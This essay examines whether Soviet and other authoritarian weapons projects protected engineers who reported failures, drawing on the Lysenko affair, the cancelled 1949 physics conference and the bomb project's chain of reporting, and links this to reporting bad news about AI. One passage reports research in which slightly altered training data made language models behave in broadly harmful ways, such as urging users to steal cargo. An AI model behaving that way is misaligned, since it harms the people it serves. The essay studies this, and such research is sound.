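# Authoritarian technical projects that protected honest engineering reports, and what they suggest about AI

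## Why rulers are misled, and why weapons projects might be exceptions

Several authoritarian states have built advanced technology. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and launched the first satellite in 1957, and China tested its own bomb in 1964. These programmes began under Stalin and Mao, who ruled by fear and whose officials in other fields sent up false reports, most disastrously about harvests. A common explanation is that weapons engineers could report failures and ignore ideology because the ruler needed the weapons to work. Some writers now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. In the 2026 essay *Alignment to Evil*, for example, tetraspace mentions the danger of firing people for gloomy news about an AI system, and notes that Stalin, who backed the crank agronomist Trofim Lysenko, also hired nuclear physicists.

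### The dictator's information problem

A ruler who can punish anyone tends to learn less of the truth, because subordinates hide bad news from him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave this "dictator's information problem" its best-known form. Wintrobe's *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) illustrates it with the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities began sending him every prize they had for the instrument, and some of their envoys begged him to sing after dinner. Nero concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen, but he had no way of finding out whether they liked the music.

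In Wintrobe's dilemma, the more a ruler threatens his subjects, the less they dare to say anything that might displease him. He then knows less about who would turn on him, so his own power gives him reason to be afraid.

How far this holds is in dispute. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, find that the dilemma arises only when a regime is repressive enough. In the full model, which appears in the working-paper version (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a popular ruler always receives public support, and an unpopular ruler is more likely to receive it the more repressive the regime is. Suppose a ruler starts with an even chance of being popular. If an unpopular ruler would receive public support one time in ten, then receiving it raises the chance that he is popular to about 91 per cent. If fear would make people support an unpopular ruler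 nine times in ten, the chance rises only to about 53 per cent, so he learns almost nothing from their support.

But repression also makes it easier to send in the security forces. A mildly repressive ruler can trust displays of public support, so he has no dilemma. Above a certain level of repression, he must either order a crackdown that he may not need or risk relying on support that may be feigned. A very repressive ruler cracks down, since doing so is easy for him. A moderately repressive one may rely on the support and be wrong. Gehlbach and colleagues give the example of Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania, who walked onto a balcony in December 1989 expecting support from a crowd that his own party had assembled. The crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days.

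Force can therefore partly make up for a ruler's lack of knowledge when the danger is a crowd, but it can't make a bomb explode if the detonator is badly designed. This is a large part of why weapons projects might be different.

A ruler who tries to solve this problem by picking better advisers faces a trade-off between competence and loyalty. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes a dictator who relies on one lieutenant to judge whether a plot against him is serious. The lieutenant can take a bribe and change sides, and the dictator can punish him only if the plot fails. A competent lieutenant seldom mistakes a weak plot for a strong one. When he judges a plot to be strong, he can be fairly sure it will succeed, so he will accept a smaller bribe than a less competent lieutenant would.

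If weak and strong plots are equally likely and the punishment for a failed betrayal is worth 100, a lieutenant who recognises a weak plot only 20 per cent of the time will want a reward of more than 80 to change sides. One who recognises it 90 per cent of the time will want only a little more than 10. An insecure dictator therefore has a reason to prefer the less able lieutenant, even though this means getting bad advice.

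This trade-off should matter less for engineers. Skill in metallurgy does not help anyone judge when a coup will succeed, so a dictator risks less by employing an excellent metallurgist than an excellent general or police chief. But the head of a large weapons programme is a political figure as well as a technical one, so the ruler has the usual reasons to worry about how clever he is.

Even loyal subordinates can have reason to distort their reports. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that employees have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on subjective judgments of their work. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the mechanism with a boss who wants to know the best value of some design parameter. He has a rough guess and pays an employee to work out a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss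 can reward the employee only for coming close to the rough guess, so the employee does well to find out what the boss thinks and tell him that. Prendergast suggests that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest. A ruler who can have people shot will find it harder to promise them that their answers won't affect how they are treated.

Layers of management probably make this worse. In Prendergast's model, a sensible boss would hide his opinion until the last moment, yet real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions known. One explanation, from Overcoming Bias, is that most bosses have bosses of their own, who also judge them by comparing opinions. A minister looks foolish to the ruler if his engineers contradict him, so he makes sure they know his view beforehand.

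In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins find that employees competing for promotion become yes-men when their supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little further information arrives afterwards. A weapons test provides such information, and its result is very hard to explain away.

This also happens in democracies. HealthCare.gov, the American government's health-insurance website, opened on 1 October 2013 and was close to unusable for its first weeks. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* includes lawmakers' complaints that Congress was told as late as September that the project was on track, although outside consultants had given a clear warning in March. Dictatorship increases the penalties and removes ways for the news to bypass officials. Egorov and Sonin point out that a ruler hesitates to allow a free press because it would inform his subjects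 as well as him.

### The proposed exception

The argument for an exception is that when a technology must work, the ruler needs the truth about it and so protects the people who tell it. The usual example is Stalin's bomb. In the version given in The American Spectator's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), a review of David Holloway's book of the same name, Stalin called off a conference that threatened Soviet physics and told Lavrentiy Beria, the police chief who oversaw the bomb project, to "Leave them in peace".

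Some evidence from outside weapons laboratories suggests that what rulers tolerate depends on what they need. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, notes that some authoritarian armies promote able officers and share information in wartime, while others punish such officers and block information sharing. Talmadge (2015), in *The Dictator's Army*, traces the difference to the threats a regime faces. A regime that fears a coup is likely to adopt practices that waste its army's strength. Egorov and Sonin cite a similar finding from China, where Mattingly studied 12,000 military appointments and concluded that when a regime's worries shift from foreign enemies to domestic ones, it appoints fewer officers with combat experience and more loyal ones. They also describe their earlier work with Guriev, which found that dictatorships with more oil have less media freedom. They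 explain that a ruler without oil money needs competent officials and so tolerates a press that exposes bad ones, while an oil-rich ruler has less need to be well informed.

These tendencies come from armies and newspapers rather than design bureaus, but they are consistent with the argument. They also suggest a limit to it, since a ruler may fear a foreign enemy and his own generals at the same time.

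A harder problem for this argument is that a ruler can need the truth and still not get it. A ruler about to start a war badly needs to know whether he will win. Yet Egorov and Sonin count Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine among their examples of dictators with poor information, apparently about the readiness of Russia's own forces as well as about Ukraine. However much a ruler needs the truth, his subordinates will tell him only if they expect to be safer speaking than staying silent.

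### Failure, danger and ideology

"Bad news" can mean several different things. A report of failure is news that a device does not work or will be late, as when an engineer tells the minister that the rocket's fuel pump seizes after forty seconds. A report of danger is news that a device works but may harm its owner or others. For example, a chemist might tell the minister that the new pesticide kills locusts but is seeping into the city's drinking water. An ideological objection is a claim that a theory or method is politically wrong, whatever its technical merit, as when a party philosopher says that quantum mechanics contradicts materialism and that physicists should stop teaching it.

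A ruler has different reasons to listen in each case. A report that a pump has seized helps him get the rocket he wants, even if he dislikes hearing it. The chemist is asking him to delay or give up something he already has, and the harm may fall on other people or come after his death. The philosopher is usually outside the project and criticizes the engineers themselves. A ruler who dismisses that criticism gives the engineers professional autonomy, meaning control over their own methods and technical judgments. This autonomy is valuable to them, but the ruler has not yet heard any news about the device. The cancelled physics conference involved an ideological objection, so on its own it is not evidence of how Stalin would have received a report that the bomb did not work, still less a report that it worked and was dangerous.

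In AI, the corresponding bad news is often about misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers or owner did not intend. In one example from Zershaaneh Qureshi's interview with the researcher Owain Evans, his team found that fairly small changes to training data made models behave in broadly harmful ways. The models suggested that users steal cargo from ships, and put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a dinner party of historical figures. News of misalignment can be a report of failure, if the system will not do what its owner asks, or of danger, if the system currently does everything its owner asks but may do something else later.

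### When an engineer reports a flaw

A small model helps to show what an engineer has to weigh. It is an illustration only, with invented numbers.

An engineer finds a flaw. If he reports it he suffers a cost B, which might be a reprimand, a lost bonus or a suspicion of sabotage. If he stays silent he suffers a larger cost P, but only if the flaw later comes to light and investigators trace it to him, which happens with probability q. The expected cost of silence is q times P, so he reports the flaw if

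B < q × P

Now write B as a fraction b of P. P appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

b < q

Suppose an engineer faces a penalty of P = 100 if a flaw he hid is exposed, and a tenth of that (b = 0.1) if he reports it himself. For a bomb with a fixed test date, let the chance of exposure, q, be 0.95. Staying silent then carries an expected penalty of 95, compared with 10 for reporting, so he reports the flaw. If the flaw rarely shows and q is only 0.05, the expected penalty for silence drops to 5, which is less than the penalty for reporting, so he says nothing.

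Suppose the ruler becomes ten times as harsh with everybody. The bomb engineer now compares 100 with 950 and still reports, while the engineer with the hidden flaw compares 100 with 50 and still keeps quiet. Neither decision changes, because the penalties for honesty and silence rise in the same proportion. Raising P alone would help in theory, but a ruler who already shoots people for concealment can hardly punish it more severely.

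He can instead lower B through a protector, an official with access to the ruler who shields engineers from punishment or political attack. With the hidden flaw, a protector would have to bring B below 5, so that engineers lose almost nothing by being honest. The other option is to raise q with a decisive test, a trial on a known date whose result the ruler can see without relying on the engineers' word. Such a test also solves the problem in Prendergast's model, because the boss no longer has to grade answers against his own guess.

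A test date alone may not be enough to make an engineer report a flaw, because q is the chance that the test reveals the flaw multiplied by the chance that investigators find the engineer who knew about it. If the first chance is 0.95 and investigators find him half the time, q is 0.475, well above 0.1. If thousands of people work in sealed-off departments and investigators find him only one time in twenty, q drops below 0.05, and he is better off saying nothing even if the bomb then fails in front of the ruler.

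Delay also makes an engineer less likely to report a flaw. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Putkaradze (2024) assumes that advisers never reduce their deception, because sudden honesty would make the situation look worse and they cannot admit to having lied before. The dictator in the model relies on what they tell him. His control is effective for a few months to a year, then decays over many years while he believes that things are going reasonably well. Putkaradze matches the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. Because he assumes from the start that deception grows, a fit to one country's grain figures is weak support for that assumption, but the reasoning about advisers also applies to engineers. On the day the engineer finds the flaw, B is what he would suffer for reporting it. A year later, B also includes what he would suffer for having hidden it, so b rises towards 1. Once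 b passes 0.95, even the bomb engineer stays silent and hopes the test succeeds.

Reports of danger are less likely to meet the same condition. A scheduled test will reveal that a bomb cannot explode, but the only trial the minister has ordered for the pesticide tests whether it kills locusts, and it passes. The poisoning may take years to appear, and by then the chemist may have retired, so q is low. B may also be higher, because his warning would spoil a success. Even if he gives it, the minister can still order the spraying to go ahead, because the condition covers only the decision to speak.

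## Soviet physics and genetics, 1948 to 1949: did the bomb save physics?

The physics conference that Stalin supposedly called off was due to open in March 1949. Its keenest organisers wanted to repeat what had happened seven months earlier in genetics, when Trofim Lysenko and his followers ended open debate in the field. The historian Alexei Kojevnikov, who worked through the conference committee's papers, doubts the usual explanation for why physics escaped, which is that physicists had a bomb to build while geneticists had nothing comparable to offer.

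### Lysenko's victory in August 1948

Lysenko was an agronomist who rejected genetics and taught that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired during life. He called this "Michurinist biology", after the Russian plant breeder Ivan Michurin. By the late 1930s he had a near-monopoly over the agricultural sciences. Nikolai Vavilov, a leading geneticist, starved to death in prison in 1943.

In the spring of 1948, Lysenko was losing ground. Kojevnikov, in *President of Stalin's Academy* (1996), explains that the party's propaganda department had invited scholars to hold "creative disputes" and criticise their superiors. Geneticists wrote to the Central Committee and held meetings against Lysenko's views, and the Academy of Sciences approved a plan for a genetics institute outside his control. In April Yuri Zhdanov, the party official in charge of science, joined the critics. Under party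 etiquette, Lysenko could not complain about criticism from below, so he wrote to Stalin to complain about Zhdanov instead, and Zhdanov had to recant as a result.

Lysenko then called a session of the Academy of Agricultural Sciences, which he headed, and ran it like a party congress. Under congress rules, members could argue until the vote, but then the losing side had to dissolve and nobody could reopen the question. He kept the preparations secret so that the Academy of Sciences could not interfere, and most of his critics did not attend.

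Stalin edited Lysenko's speech himself. *We can always shoot them later* (Baxter, 2009), a review of Ethan Pollock's archival history of these campaigns, describes Stalin's notes. Where Lysenko claimed that all science was based on class, Stalin wrote, "Ha ha! And what about mathematics? And Darwinism?" He cut whole passages that dismissed science in capitalist countries. He also disliked Lysenko's plan to rest his case on the Central Committee's approval. But some of those present went on defending genetics, and towards the end Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had examined and approved his report. The audience stood and applauded, and Lysenko's opponents recanted one after another.

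Stalin's notes complicate the idea that he put doctrine above results. Pollock, in Baxter's summary, thinks Stalin wanted to present Lysenko's claims as universal science. If so, Stalin was wrong about which biology was correct. This is the usual information problem of dictators, and after August nobody could safely correct him.

### A similar meeting for physics

Physicists at Moscow University saw the August session as an opportunity. They had long quarrelled with the Academy of Sciences, accusing its members of monopolising journals, privileges and money. In 1944 the university's physics department had passed over Igor Tamm for the chair of theoretical physics, although he had created it. Angry academicians pressed the ministry to intervene, and in 1946 they got a dean and a professor they had chosen, neither of whom lasted a year. According to Baxter, the academy had the prestigious war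 research, including the bomb, while the university's physicists tended to be younger and closer to the party.

In November 1948 the Ministry of Higher Education drafted a letter asking Georgy Malenkov, a secretary of the Central Committee, for permission to hold a physics conference. In it the ministry complained that physicists were failing to criticise idealism, which in Soviet usage meant the doctrine that objects do not exist outside the mind. Philosophers had found idealism in Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics and in Einstein's theory of relativity. The minister was to send the letter jointly with Sergei Vavilov, president of the Academy of Sciences and Nikolai's brother. Lysenko had won in August partly by keeping the academy out, and Vavilov added a phrase that gave it a part in the physics conference.

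An organising committee under the deputy minister, Aleksandr Topchiev, began with a harmless subject, the state of physics and the training of physicists. On 31 January 1949 the party Secretariat, which handled the Central Committee's routine business, approved the plan and set the conference for 21 to 26 March. The committee met forty-one times in three months, and the mood grew harsher. University physicists and their allies attended at least twice as often as their opponents and spoke at least three times as often. They wanted a conference on the level of the August session.

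At the end of January *Pravda* attacked a group of theatre critics, and speakers in the committee began looking for "cosmopolitans", a label for people, most of them Jewish, who supposedly grovelled to the West. One speaker accused the dead physicist Leonid Mandelstam of having worked for Germany, and a former pupil managed to defend him. Nobody could help Yakov Frenkel, who in 1931 had openly disputed dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy.

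The committee found Vavilov's draft of the main lecture too mild. Members told him to mention the August session and cosmopolitanism, and to remove his defence of Moisei Markov, a physicist at his institute who had tried to reconcile Bohr's ideas with materialism. He reluctantly complied.

By mid-March the committee had reserved a hall, printed invitations and divided 600 places among the groups. It had approved nearly all the speeches and drafted a resolution condemning Lev Landau and Abram Joffe for servility towards the West, Piotr Kapitza and the philosopher Bonifaty Kedrov for cosmopolitanism, and Frenkel and Markov for spreading the idealist side of physical theories. The resolution also proposed a national physical society, new editorial boards for the journals, and more graduate students and research money for the universities. The conference did not open on 21 March as planned.

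### Kurchatov, Beria and the remark about shooting

Soviet physicists attributed the cancellation to a conversation between Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the bomb project, and Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw it. In their account, Kurchatov told Beria that the bomb depended on relativity and quantum mechanics, so an attack on these theories would put the project at risk, and Beria or Stalin then stopped the conference.

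One version of the story has a named source, I. Golovin, the deputy director of Kurchatov's institute. The nuclear physicist E. Kruglyakov heard it from him and included it in a 2001 book, and Ludwik Kowalski translated the passage for an online physics forum in August 2003. According to Golovin, Beria suggested a purge of idealistic physics, and Kurchatov replied at once that the bomb's design rested on the theories in question. Golovin may well have heard this from Kurchatov himself, but nothing in the passage suggests that Golovin was present at the conversation, and Kruglyakov's book came out fifty-two years after it.

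The story was circulating well before that. Kojevnikov calls it the unanimous folklore of physicists and cites two 1994 books that accept it, A. S. Sonin's history of the campaign against "physical idealism" and David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. Later writers have added precise details. Pescali (2017) writes in *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics* that Stalin cancelled the conference five days before it was due to open, and repeats Landau's joke that the physicists' survival was the first successful case of nuclear deterrence.

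Stalin's remark about shooting the physicists is less well sourced. It was in print by February 1995, in The American Spectator's review of Holloway's book, where Stalin's order to leave the physicists in peace ends with "We can always shoot them later." Pollock (2006) used the line as the title of the physics chapter in *Stalin and the Soviet science wars*, and Baxter writes that Stalin "allegedly" said it. Accounts also differ on the occasion. In TheArticle's *Stalin's bomb*, Stalin "reputedly" says it while refusing to let Beria arrest some scientists. The historian Mark Edele, in a 2017 review for Australian Book Review, presents it as a general order to leave scientists alone.

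These differences do not prove the quotation false, because people often remember a good line and forget when it was said. But if Stalin was speaking to Beria alone, the quotation depends on Beria having repeated it to someone before his execution in 1953.

### Kojevnikov's objections

Kojevnikov found records of how the party Secretariat postponed the conference, but no document that supports the Kurchatov story. On 2 April, twelve days after the missed opening, the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, proposed a new date of 10 May. Vavilov, who had signed the earlier proposals, did not sign this one. The Secretariat took up the matter on 9 April. Dmitry Shepilov, head of the propaganda department, advised it to postpone the conference because the organisers had not prepared it properly, and he suggested no new date. The Secretariat agreed, apparently without much discussion, and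 the conference never met. Kojevnikov sees no evidence that Stalin or Beria took part. He suspects a quiet intrigue by Vavilov, who seems to have been present that day on other business.

Kaftanov's letter is evidence against Pescali's version, in which Stalin personally cancelled the conference in the middle of March. A minister who knew that would hardly have proposed a new date two and a half weeks later. But the Secretariat's decision came nineteen days after the conference should have begun, so it doesn't explain why nothing happened on 21 March. The conference may simply not have been ready, since in mid-March Vavilov was still rewriting the main lecture and the Central Committee had not yet given its final approval to the texts. An instruction from Beria would also explain the delay, and he would not have needed to put it in writing.

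Kojevnikov (1999), in *Dialogues about knowledge and power in totalitarian political culture*, also argues that Kurchatov's position was not secure in March 1949, because he had not yet shown that he could build a bomb. The first test came only on 29 August. In his account, nobody could say, even unofficially, that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. Kojevnikov adds that Kurchatov sometimes signed his letters "soldier Kurchatov", kept to his own field and was very unlikely to bargain with Stalin.

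These points are weaker than they look. In Golovin's version, Kurchatov's superior raises a matter that affects his work, and Kurchatov answers without bargaining or mentioning philosophy. Stalin had also favoured the bomb scientists long before they had a result to show him. According to Kurchatov's notes of a meeting in January 1946, Stalin said that Soviet scientists were too modest to notice how poorly they lived, and promised the most important of them country houses and cars.

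A better objection is that the conference may not have posed the threat Kurchatov warned about. Kojevnikov reports that nobody in the committee accused quantum mechanics itself of idealism. The speakers accused individuals, chiefly influential academicians, and the resolution would have upset the hierarchy of Soviet physics without banning any theory.

Baxter, by contrast, writes that the university physicists attacked Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle as anti-materialist, and that many committee members expected the supporters of quantum mechanics and relativity to be routed. The draft resolution fits Kojevnikov's account better. But Beria was not a physicist, and if he had heard only that an attack on idealistic physics was planned, he might not have known the difference.

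Kojevnikov also writes that the committee's criticism did not touch the people working on the bomb. That would suggest the project protected its physicists without any conversation with Beria, because the attackers already knew whom to avoid. But the protection can't have been complete, because the committee condemned Landau by name while he was doing calculations for the project. Some committee members may not have known about his work, since the project was secret.

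### Rival explanations and the "nuclear shield"

Whether the bomb saved physics remains an open question. Pechenkin (2025) writes in *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union* that there is no documented explanation for why the physics conference never took place. Pollock's archival records contain no stated reason either. Baxter thinks the reason is obvious enough, since there would have been no Soviet bomb without quantum physics.

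Kojevnikov lists several explanations from other Russian historians. M. D. Akhundov suggests that the authorities cancelled the conference for security reasons, presumably because a gathering of 600 physicists was a risk while the bomb was secret. K. A. Tomilin thinks that the academy's physicists prevailed in the late committee sessions, which left the conference without a purpose. They fended off accusations against Tamm and Vladimir Fock, but the resolution still named six other people. V. Esakov proposes a bargain in which Vavilov made Topchiev the academy's chief scientific secretary in exchange for the cancellation. Topchiev did get that post, and at the Secretariat's meeting of 9 April Vavilov proposed electing him a full member of the academy. The timing is suggestive, but his explanation too is a guess about a private conversation.

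Vizgin (1999) argues in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* that through the 1940s and 1950s physicists used their nuclear work as a shield against philosophical attacks and charges of cosmopolitanism, and so spared physics the fate of biology. This broader explanation is easier to believe than the story of a single dramatic warning, since everyone in Soviet science knew after Hiroshima what physics could do for the state.

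But Vizgin also argues that physicists had already won the fight over relativity and quantum theory in the 1930s, and that their victory made the later bomb project possible. The bomb cannot have saved the theories in that decade. The theories' survival also did not protect the physicists themselves. Physics Today's *The Life and Fate of a Soviet Physicist* tells of Lev Shubnikov, who had made pioneering discoveries in magnetism and low-temperature physics. Stalin's secret police executed him in November 1937, when he was 36.

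Other disciplines survived ideological attack without a weapons project to protect them. Linguistics had a possible counterpart to Lysenko in the late Nikolai Marr, whose anti-Western "new doctrine on language" enjoyed official favour. In June 1950 Stalin joined the debate in *Pravda*, and Soviet linguists dropped Marr's doctrine for traditional comparative linguistics, which was as international as genetics. In chemistry, ideologists attacked the theory of resonance, which draws on quantum mechanics to describe molecules. Pechenkin finds that neither this campaign nor the one in physics did considerable damage to research, although both encouraged conformism and narrowed what scientists studied.

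The ruin of genetics may need more explaining than the survival of physics. Kojevnikov thinks the physicists escaped through skill or luck in party politics. The same could be said of Lysenko's victory, since he had been close to defeat a few months earlier. The bomb probably made officials more careful with physicists, but there is no proof that it decided the fate of the conference.

### Why genetics had no shield

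Stalin had reason to want good agricultural science as well as good physics. Kojevnikov describes a country of burned-out villages and starving peasants after the war. Lysenko promised huge increases in crop yields, which Baxter notes never materialised. By 1948 Lysenko had been influential for more than a decade, yet Stalin still backed him that year. The need for results was evidently not enough to make Stalin protect the people who could supply them.

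A harvest is a poor test of a theory. If a new seed treatment is meant to raise wheat yields by a tenth, in a region where the weather can move the harvest by a quarter from one year to the next, a single harvest is weak evidence either way, and there is only one a year. Scientists can control for the weather by sowing treated and untreated seed side by side, but then the ruler depends on whoever runs the trial and reports the result. Lysenko was president of the agricultural academy and director of the Academy of Sciences' genetics institute, so many of those reports would have come from people whose careers he controlled. Farm managers and local officials already had reason to inflate their harvests and could just as easily credit a good one to Lysenko's methods, so the reports could have favored him without any conspiracy.

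Unlike genetics, nuclear physics had already passed a decisive test when American bombs destroyed two cities. According to Baxter, Holloway argues that Stalin and Beria knew from their spies that Western physics had produced the American bomb, and so could not be useless idealist nonsense. The Soviet project would soon face its own test, with Beria watching. This made relativity harder for a philosopher to discredit with Stalin than genetics was for a biologist, who had only to explain away some disappointing crops.

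Political economy was in an even worse position, because its only test was Stalin's opinion. The party planned an official textbook in 1937. In 1951, after many drafts, more than 250 economists and party members discussed it for over five weeks and gave 110 speeches. Baxter explains that it was hard to know what Stalin wanted to hear. This is close to the yes-man problem that Prendergast described, but harder because Stalin kept changing his mind. The book appeared in 1954, after his death.

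A field without a decisive test depends on the ruler's own judgment, which can still favour the scholars, as it happened to in linguistics.

The bomb protected physicists' theories better than their careers. Kapitza lost his institute in 1946 after clashing with Beria over how the bomb project was run. Joffe gave up the directorship of his Leningrad institute in October 1950, more than a year after the successful test, as the authorities quietly reduced the number of Jewish directors. Holloway wrote that the bomb "saved a small island of intellectual autonomy". The American Spectator's reviewer replied that it had saved some dachas and labs.

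Physicists had enough autonomy to keep using relativity and quantum mechanics. But the 1949 dispute was about philosophy, patriotism and jobs, and did not involve any report of failure.

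## The Soviet atomic bomb: how technical news reached Stalin

In February 1948 the bomb project's managers sent Stalin a draft decree in which they admitted that the bomb's main components had missed the deadlines set in 1946. They attributed the delays to the novelty of the work and unforeseen difficulties. The decree moved the deadline for the first bomb to 1 March 1949, which the project also missed.

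### From the laboratory to Stalin

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small research effort into a crash programme under a Special Committee of nine people. Beria headed the committee, and only two of its members, Kurchatov and Kapitza, were scientists. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes the arrangement from Russian documents and memoirs. A new First Chief Directorate ran the mines, plants and institutes. Kurchatov directed all the project's scientific work. Yuli Khariton, a physicist with a Cambridge doctorate, became chief designer at the weapons laboratory in the closed town of Sarov. Ministers whose factories supplied the laboratory had to report to the committee every month.

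News of a serious problem would go from the engineers to Khariton or a plant director, then to Kurchatov and the directorate, then to Beria, who wrote to Stalin. *Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish, 1996), a report on a reunion of project veterans, describes Beria's memoranda as short. Each summarised an attached report and recommended a course of action if Stalin had to decide something. Stalin therefore read about most technical problems in Beria's words. Beria had reason to choose those words carefully, because he answered to Stalin for the project and, according to Shamberg, feared for his own life.

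Some bad news was easy to send. In September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria that the state of Soviet uranium work was "completely unsatisfactory" (*Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* reproduces the letter; Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). He had just studied some 3,000 pages of intelligence on foreign research, and he contrasted the huge effort abroad with his own laboratory's lack of equipment and raw materials. He also complained that nobody was in overall charge. Kurchatov was reporting failure, but he blamed other organisations and invited Beria to take more control, which Beria did by the end of the year.

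### How Beria checked what he heard

Beria knew no physics and did not trust physicists. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian, says Beria came to see the first experimental reactor run in December 1946. He asked "Is that it?" and how he could be sure it was working. On another visit, according to a story Holloway repeats, Beria asked the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov how he knew that a piece of metal was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was. When Beria objected that somebody could have heated it, Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see that it didn't cool down. Beria walked off.

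Soviet spies had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, mostly through Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on it at Los Alamos. Kurchatov could secretly check his colleagues' results against American ones. Many of them believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition.

Sometimes there really was another group. In *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, Kozhevnikov (1991) writes that the project's leaders gave similar tasks to two teams to see how their results would differ. He suspects that Beria also liked this system because it kept scientists dependent on him. (Kozhevnikov later wrote about the 1949 physics conference under another spelling of his name.)

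The project also had informers. Every nuclear plant had an official known as Beria's representative, who acted as a kind of deputy director. At a banquet in the Urals, one of these men told Khariton that he received a great many letters about him but didn't believe any of them. Informers had plenty to write about, since Khariton was Jewish, had studied abroad, and had a mother living in Jerusalem.

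In the engineer's choice described earlier, hiding a flaw makes sense only if exposure is unlikely. Several imperfect checks can together make exposure likely. Suppose intelligence, a rival team and a plant official would each catch a hidden flaw half the time. If they work independently, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But these checks were not equally good at finding flaws. A rival team could find an error in a calculation, whereas an informer was more likely to report that an engineer had a suspicious relative. Informers could even make honesty more dangerous by giving the police a political explanation for any fault an engineer admitted.

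The final check was the test itself, on 29 August 1949. Beria watched from the command post and stationed Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had seen an American test at Bikini Atoll in 1946, at an observation post. After the explosion, Beria asked Meshcheryakov whether it looked like the American one and whether Kurchatov was bluffing before he telephoned Stalin. The written report that Beria and Kurchatov sent Stalin the next day gave the force as at least 10,000 tons of TNT. The Nuclear Weapon Archive puts it at 22,000 tons, so the report, if anything, understated it.

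### Kapitza's letters

On 3 October 1945 Kapitza wrote directly to Stalin, saying that Beria should learn more respect for scientists and asking to leave the project. Stalin did not answer. On 25 November Kapitza wrote again, at length, comparing Beria to a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. He proposed that the project draw up a two-year plan, concentrate on one route to the bomb instead of spreading its resources over several, and require a scientist's signature on administrators' orders. In a postscript he asked Stalin to show Beria the letter, explaining that it was useful advice and not a denunciation.

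Stalin released Kapitza from the Special Committee in December and the following April sent him a friendly note: "I have received all your letters. They have much to teach."

Kapitza's fall came four months later, over a different technology. He also ran a government department that made liquid oxygen for industry by a method he had invented. A state commission examined his latest machine in April 1946 and found only slight defects. In May the government told the commission to review all his oxygen work and added new members, including three engineers Kapitza regarded as scientific opponents. In June the enlarged commission reported that German machines were much more economical. In August Stalin signed a decree dismissing Kapitza from the oxygen department and from his own institute.

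Kozhevnikov has only circumstantial evidence, but he thinks Beria probably arranged this. Kapitza's method was later widely used in the Soviet Union and abroad, so the second verdict looks more political than technical. It seems that a Soviet commission could still give powerful people the technical opinion they wanted, even about a machine the state needed.

Kapitza moved to his country house, where he did small experiments and kept publishing. He lost his university post in January 1950, apparently for failing to attend celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. Shamberg remarks that very few people who confronted Beria were so lucky.

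Kozhevnikov argues that Kapitza's threats to resign were rhetoric, and that he wanted more power over the project, perhaps even command of it. Kapitza complained of being responsible for everything while having "no power to do things my way", and he disagreed with most of the other members as well as with Beria. His letters to Stalin did not report that a device had failed. They show that a famous scientist could insult Beria's competence to Stalin and live, but they did not change how Beria ran the project.

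Kovalchuk and colleagues, writing for the institute that Kurchatov founded, give a much warmer account of the Special Committee. They quote the physicist Evgeny Velikhov on the committee's minutes. According to Velikhov, the minutes show Kurchatov saying what he needs and Beria turning it into state orders, and no government has ever given scientists so much power. Minutes tend to record decisions and leave out bullying, so they are weak evidence against Kapitza's description of the meetings.

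### Failing plants

The enrichment plant in the Urals had problems as soon as its first sections started in 1948. It pumped uranium gas through thousands of fine filters to separate out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. Machines broke down, the gas decomposed, and almost no enriched gas reached the end of the line. German specialists inspected the plant but could not help.

Then Beria visited. Isaak Kikoin, the physicist in charge, and several others told him what they had done and what was going wrong. Beria replied that the country had given them everything they asked for. He gave them three months and said that if they failed they should "prepare rusks", meaning dried bread to take to prison. Shamberg notes that nobody took minutes, so the wording comes from memory.

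Before leaving, Beria arranged for prominent chemists to advise the plant. They and the plant's staff replaced some of the machinery, installed new motors and built a workshop to supply dry air, but the plant reached only 75 per cent enrichment, short of the 94 the bomb needed. A second plant, which separated uranium with a 6,000-ton electromagnet, raised the figure above 90 in time for a test in 1951. This kind of duplication, which Kapitza had wanted to drop, saved the uranium programme. Shamberg describes no arrests over the first plant's shortfall.

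Beria threatened these men for failing to fix the plant, but he helped them once they had described the problem, so they had some reason to report it honestly. Kikoin also had little to gain by lying, because a laboratory could measure the enrichment of a sample.

The first plutonium reactor, at the Mayak complex in the southern Urals, reached full power on 22 June 1948. After repeated breakdowns, its operators shut it down for major repairs in January 1949 and restarted it at the end of March. Shamberg's dates for this shutdown are more plausible than the year-long closure Holloway described to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, because Mayak had enough plutonium for the first bomb by the end of June 1949.

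Nobody could have hidden this breakdown, because Kurchatov and Boris Vannikov, the head of the First Chief Directorate, lived near the site for more than a year during the reactor's installation and startup, and Beria visited regularly. The episode shows that the project could survive a serious failure, but it gives little evidence about whether engineers would have reported one voluntarily.

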